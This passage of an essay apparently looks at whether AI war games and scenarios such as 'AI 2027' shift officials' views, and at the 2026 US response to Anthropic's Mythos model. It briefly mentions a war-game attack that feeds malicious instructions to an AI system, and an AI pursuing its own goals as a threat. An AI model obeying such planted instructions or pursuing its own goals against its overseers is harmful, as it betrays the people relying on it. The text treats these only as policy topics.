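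By then, President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell China one of its most powerful chips. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," Sullivan said. Thomas Schelling had recommended games as a way to overcome such failures, but a game does not help if none of its players or designers thinks of the possibility. Sullivan's answer also suggests that the players took his chip policy as their starting point, and he does not describe anyone changing their mind about it.

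In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise for members and staff of the House committees on homeland security and on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names five lawmakers from both parties who took part. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. Hackers then attacked the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need, and used AI to interfere with routing systems and spread false information. In the last attack they slipped malicious instructions to an AI system. Players had to choose which networks to defend first and judge whether moving troops would deter or provoke China.

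Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, was already alarmed about AI when he arrived at the game. Before reporters had to leave and play began, he told the room that his committee had received extensive briefings on AI, particularly on Anthropic's Mythos model and "the amount of destruction" it could do in the wrong hands. He estimated that China was three to five months behind.

### Did anyone measure a change?

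None of these organisers appears to have published a comparison of officials' beliefs before and after an exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants was forthcoming. Other evidence consists of participants' reactions. After an AI crisis simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one attendee, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that workshops like it were valuable. He may have reached this view during the simulation or attended because he already held it.

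Organisers could easily measure changes in players' views by asking each player for a few probabilities on arrival, at the end and six months later, as Vivalt and Coville did in their shorter experiments on development programmes. RAND's 119 participants would have been enough for a useful estimate. If individual changes typically varied by about 25 percentage points, the average change would be accurate to within about 5 points, though somewhat less accurate because people in the same session hear the same arguments. A comparison group that read a briefing paper instead would show whether role-playing had any effect beyond that of reading.

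There are reasons not to do this. Officials may refuse to put a number on a sensitive question, and an organiser who wants to be invited back has little to gain from finding that nobody changed their mind.

### After Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

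The Trump administration had spent the previous year mocking this kind of caution. Just before it changed course, its officials were still pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Platformer reported that the administration then revived government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that some of those officials had ridiculed. In June, an executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before a release.

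On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), the instruction was to deny foreign nationals access to the models.

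By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so it is difficult to know what persuaded the people who wrote it. McCaul, who was not one of them, gives the plainest account of a policymaker's worries, and he cited briefings about a particular model. The timing also points to Mythos, because *AI 2027* had been available for a year, and at least one senior member of the administration had read it, without any visible move towards reviewing models before release.

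A demonstration has an advantage over a story because experts can check whether an AI has broken into a computer. An official can accept their finding without first deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040. In this respect, McCaul's briefings resemble the one that corrected John Foster Dulles about Russian deaths. The company that built Mythos had an interest in making it sound powerful, but outsiders could test the ability it was publicizing.

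Scenarios may still have helped prepare officials to respond to AI risk. Vance worried about the end of cybersecurity in the same interview in which he mentioned Kokotajlo's paper, 11 months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. People who had spent years imagining dangerous models had also given the government a remedy it could adopt quickly. But American officials had been warning about Chinese hackers in ports and power networks long before *AI 2027*, so Vance's fear could have come from an ordinary intelligence briefing.

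The government's actions in June also fit a fear of foreign hackers better than a fear of losing control of AI. Testing a model before release could help with either danger, but keeping foreigners away from it would not help stop an AI from pursuing its own goals, which is the central danger in *AI 2027*.
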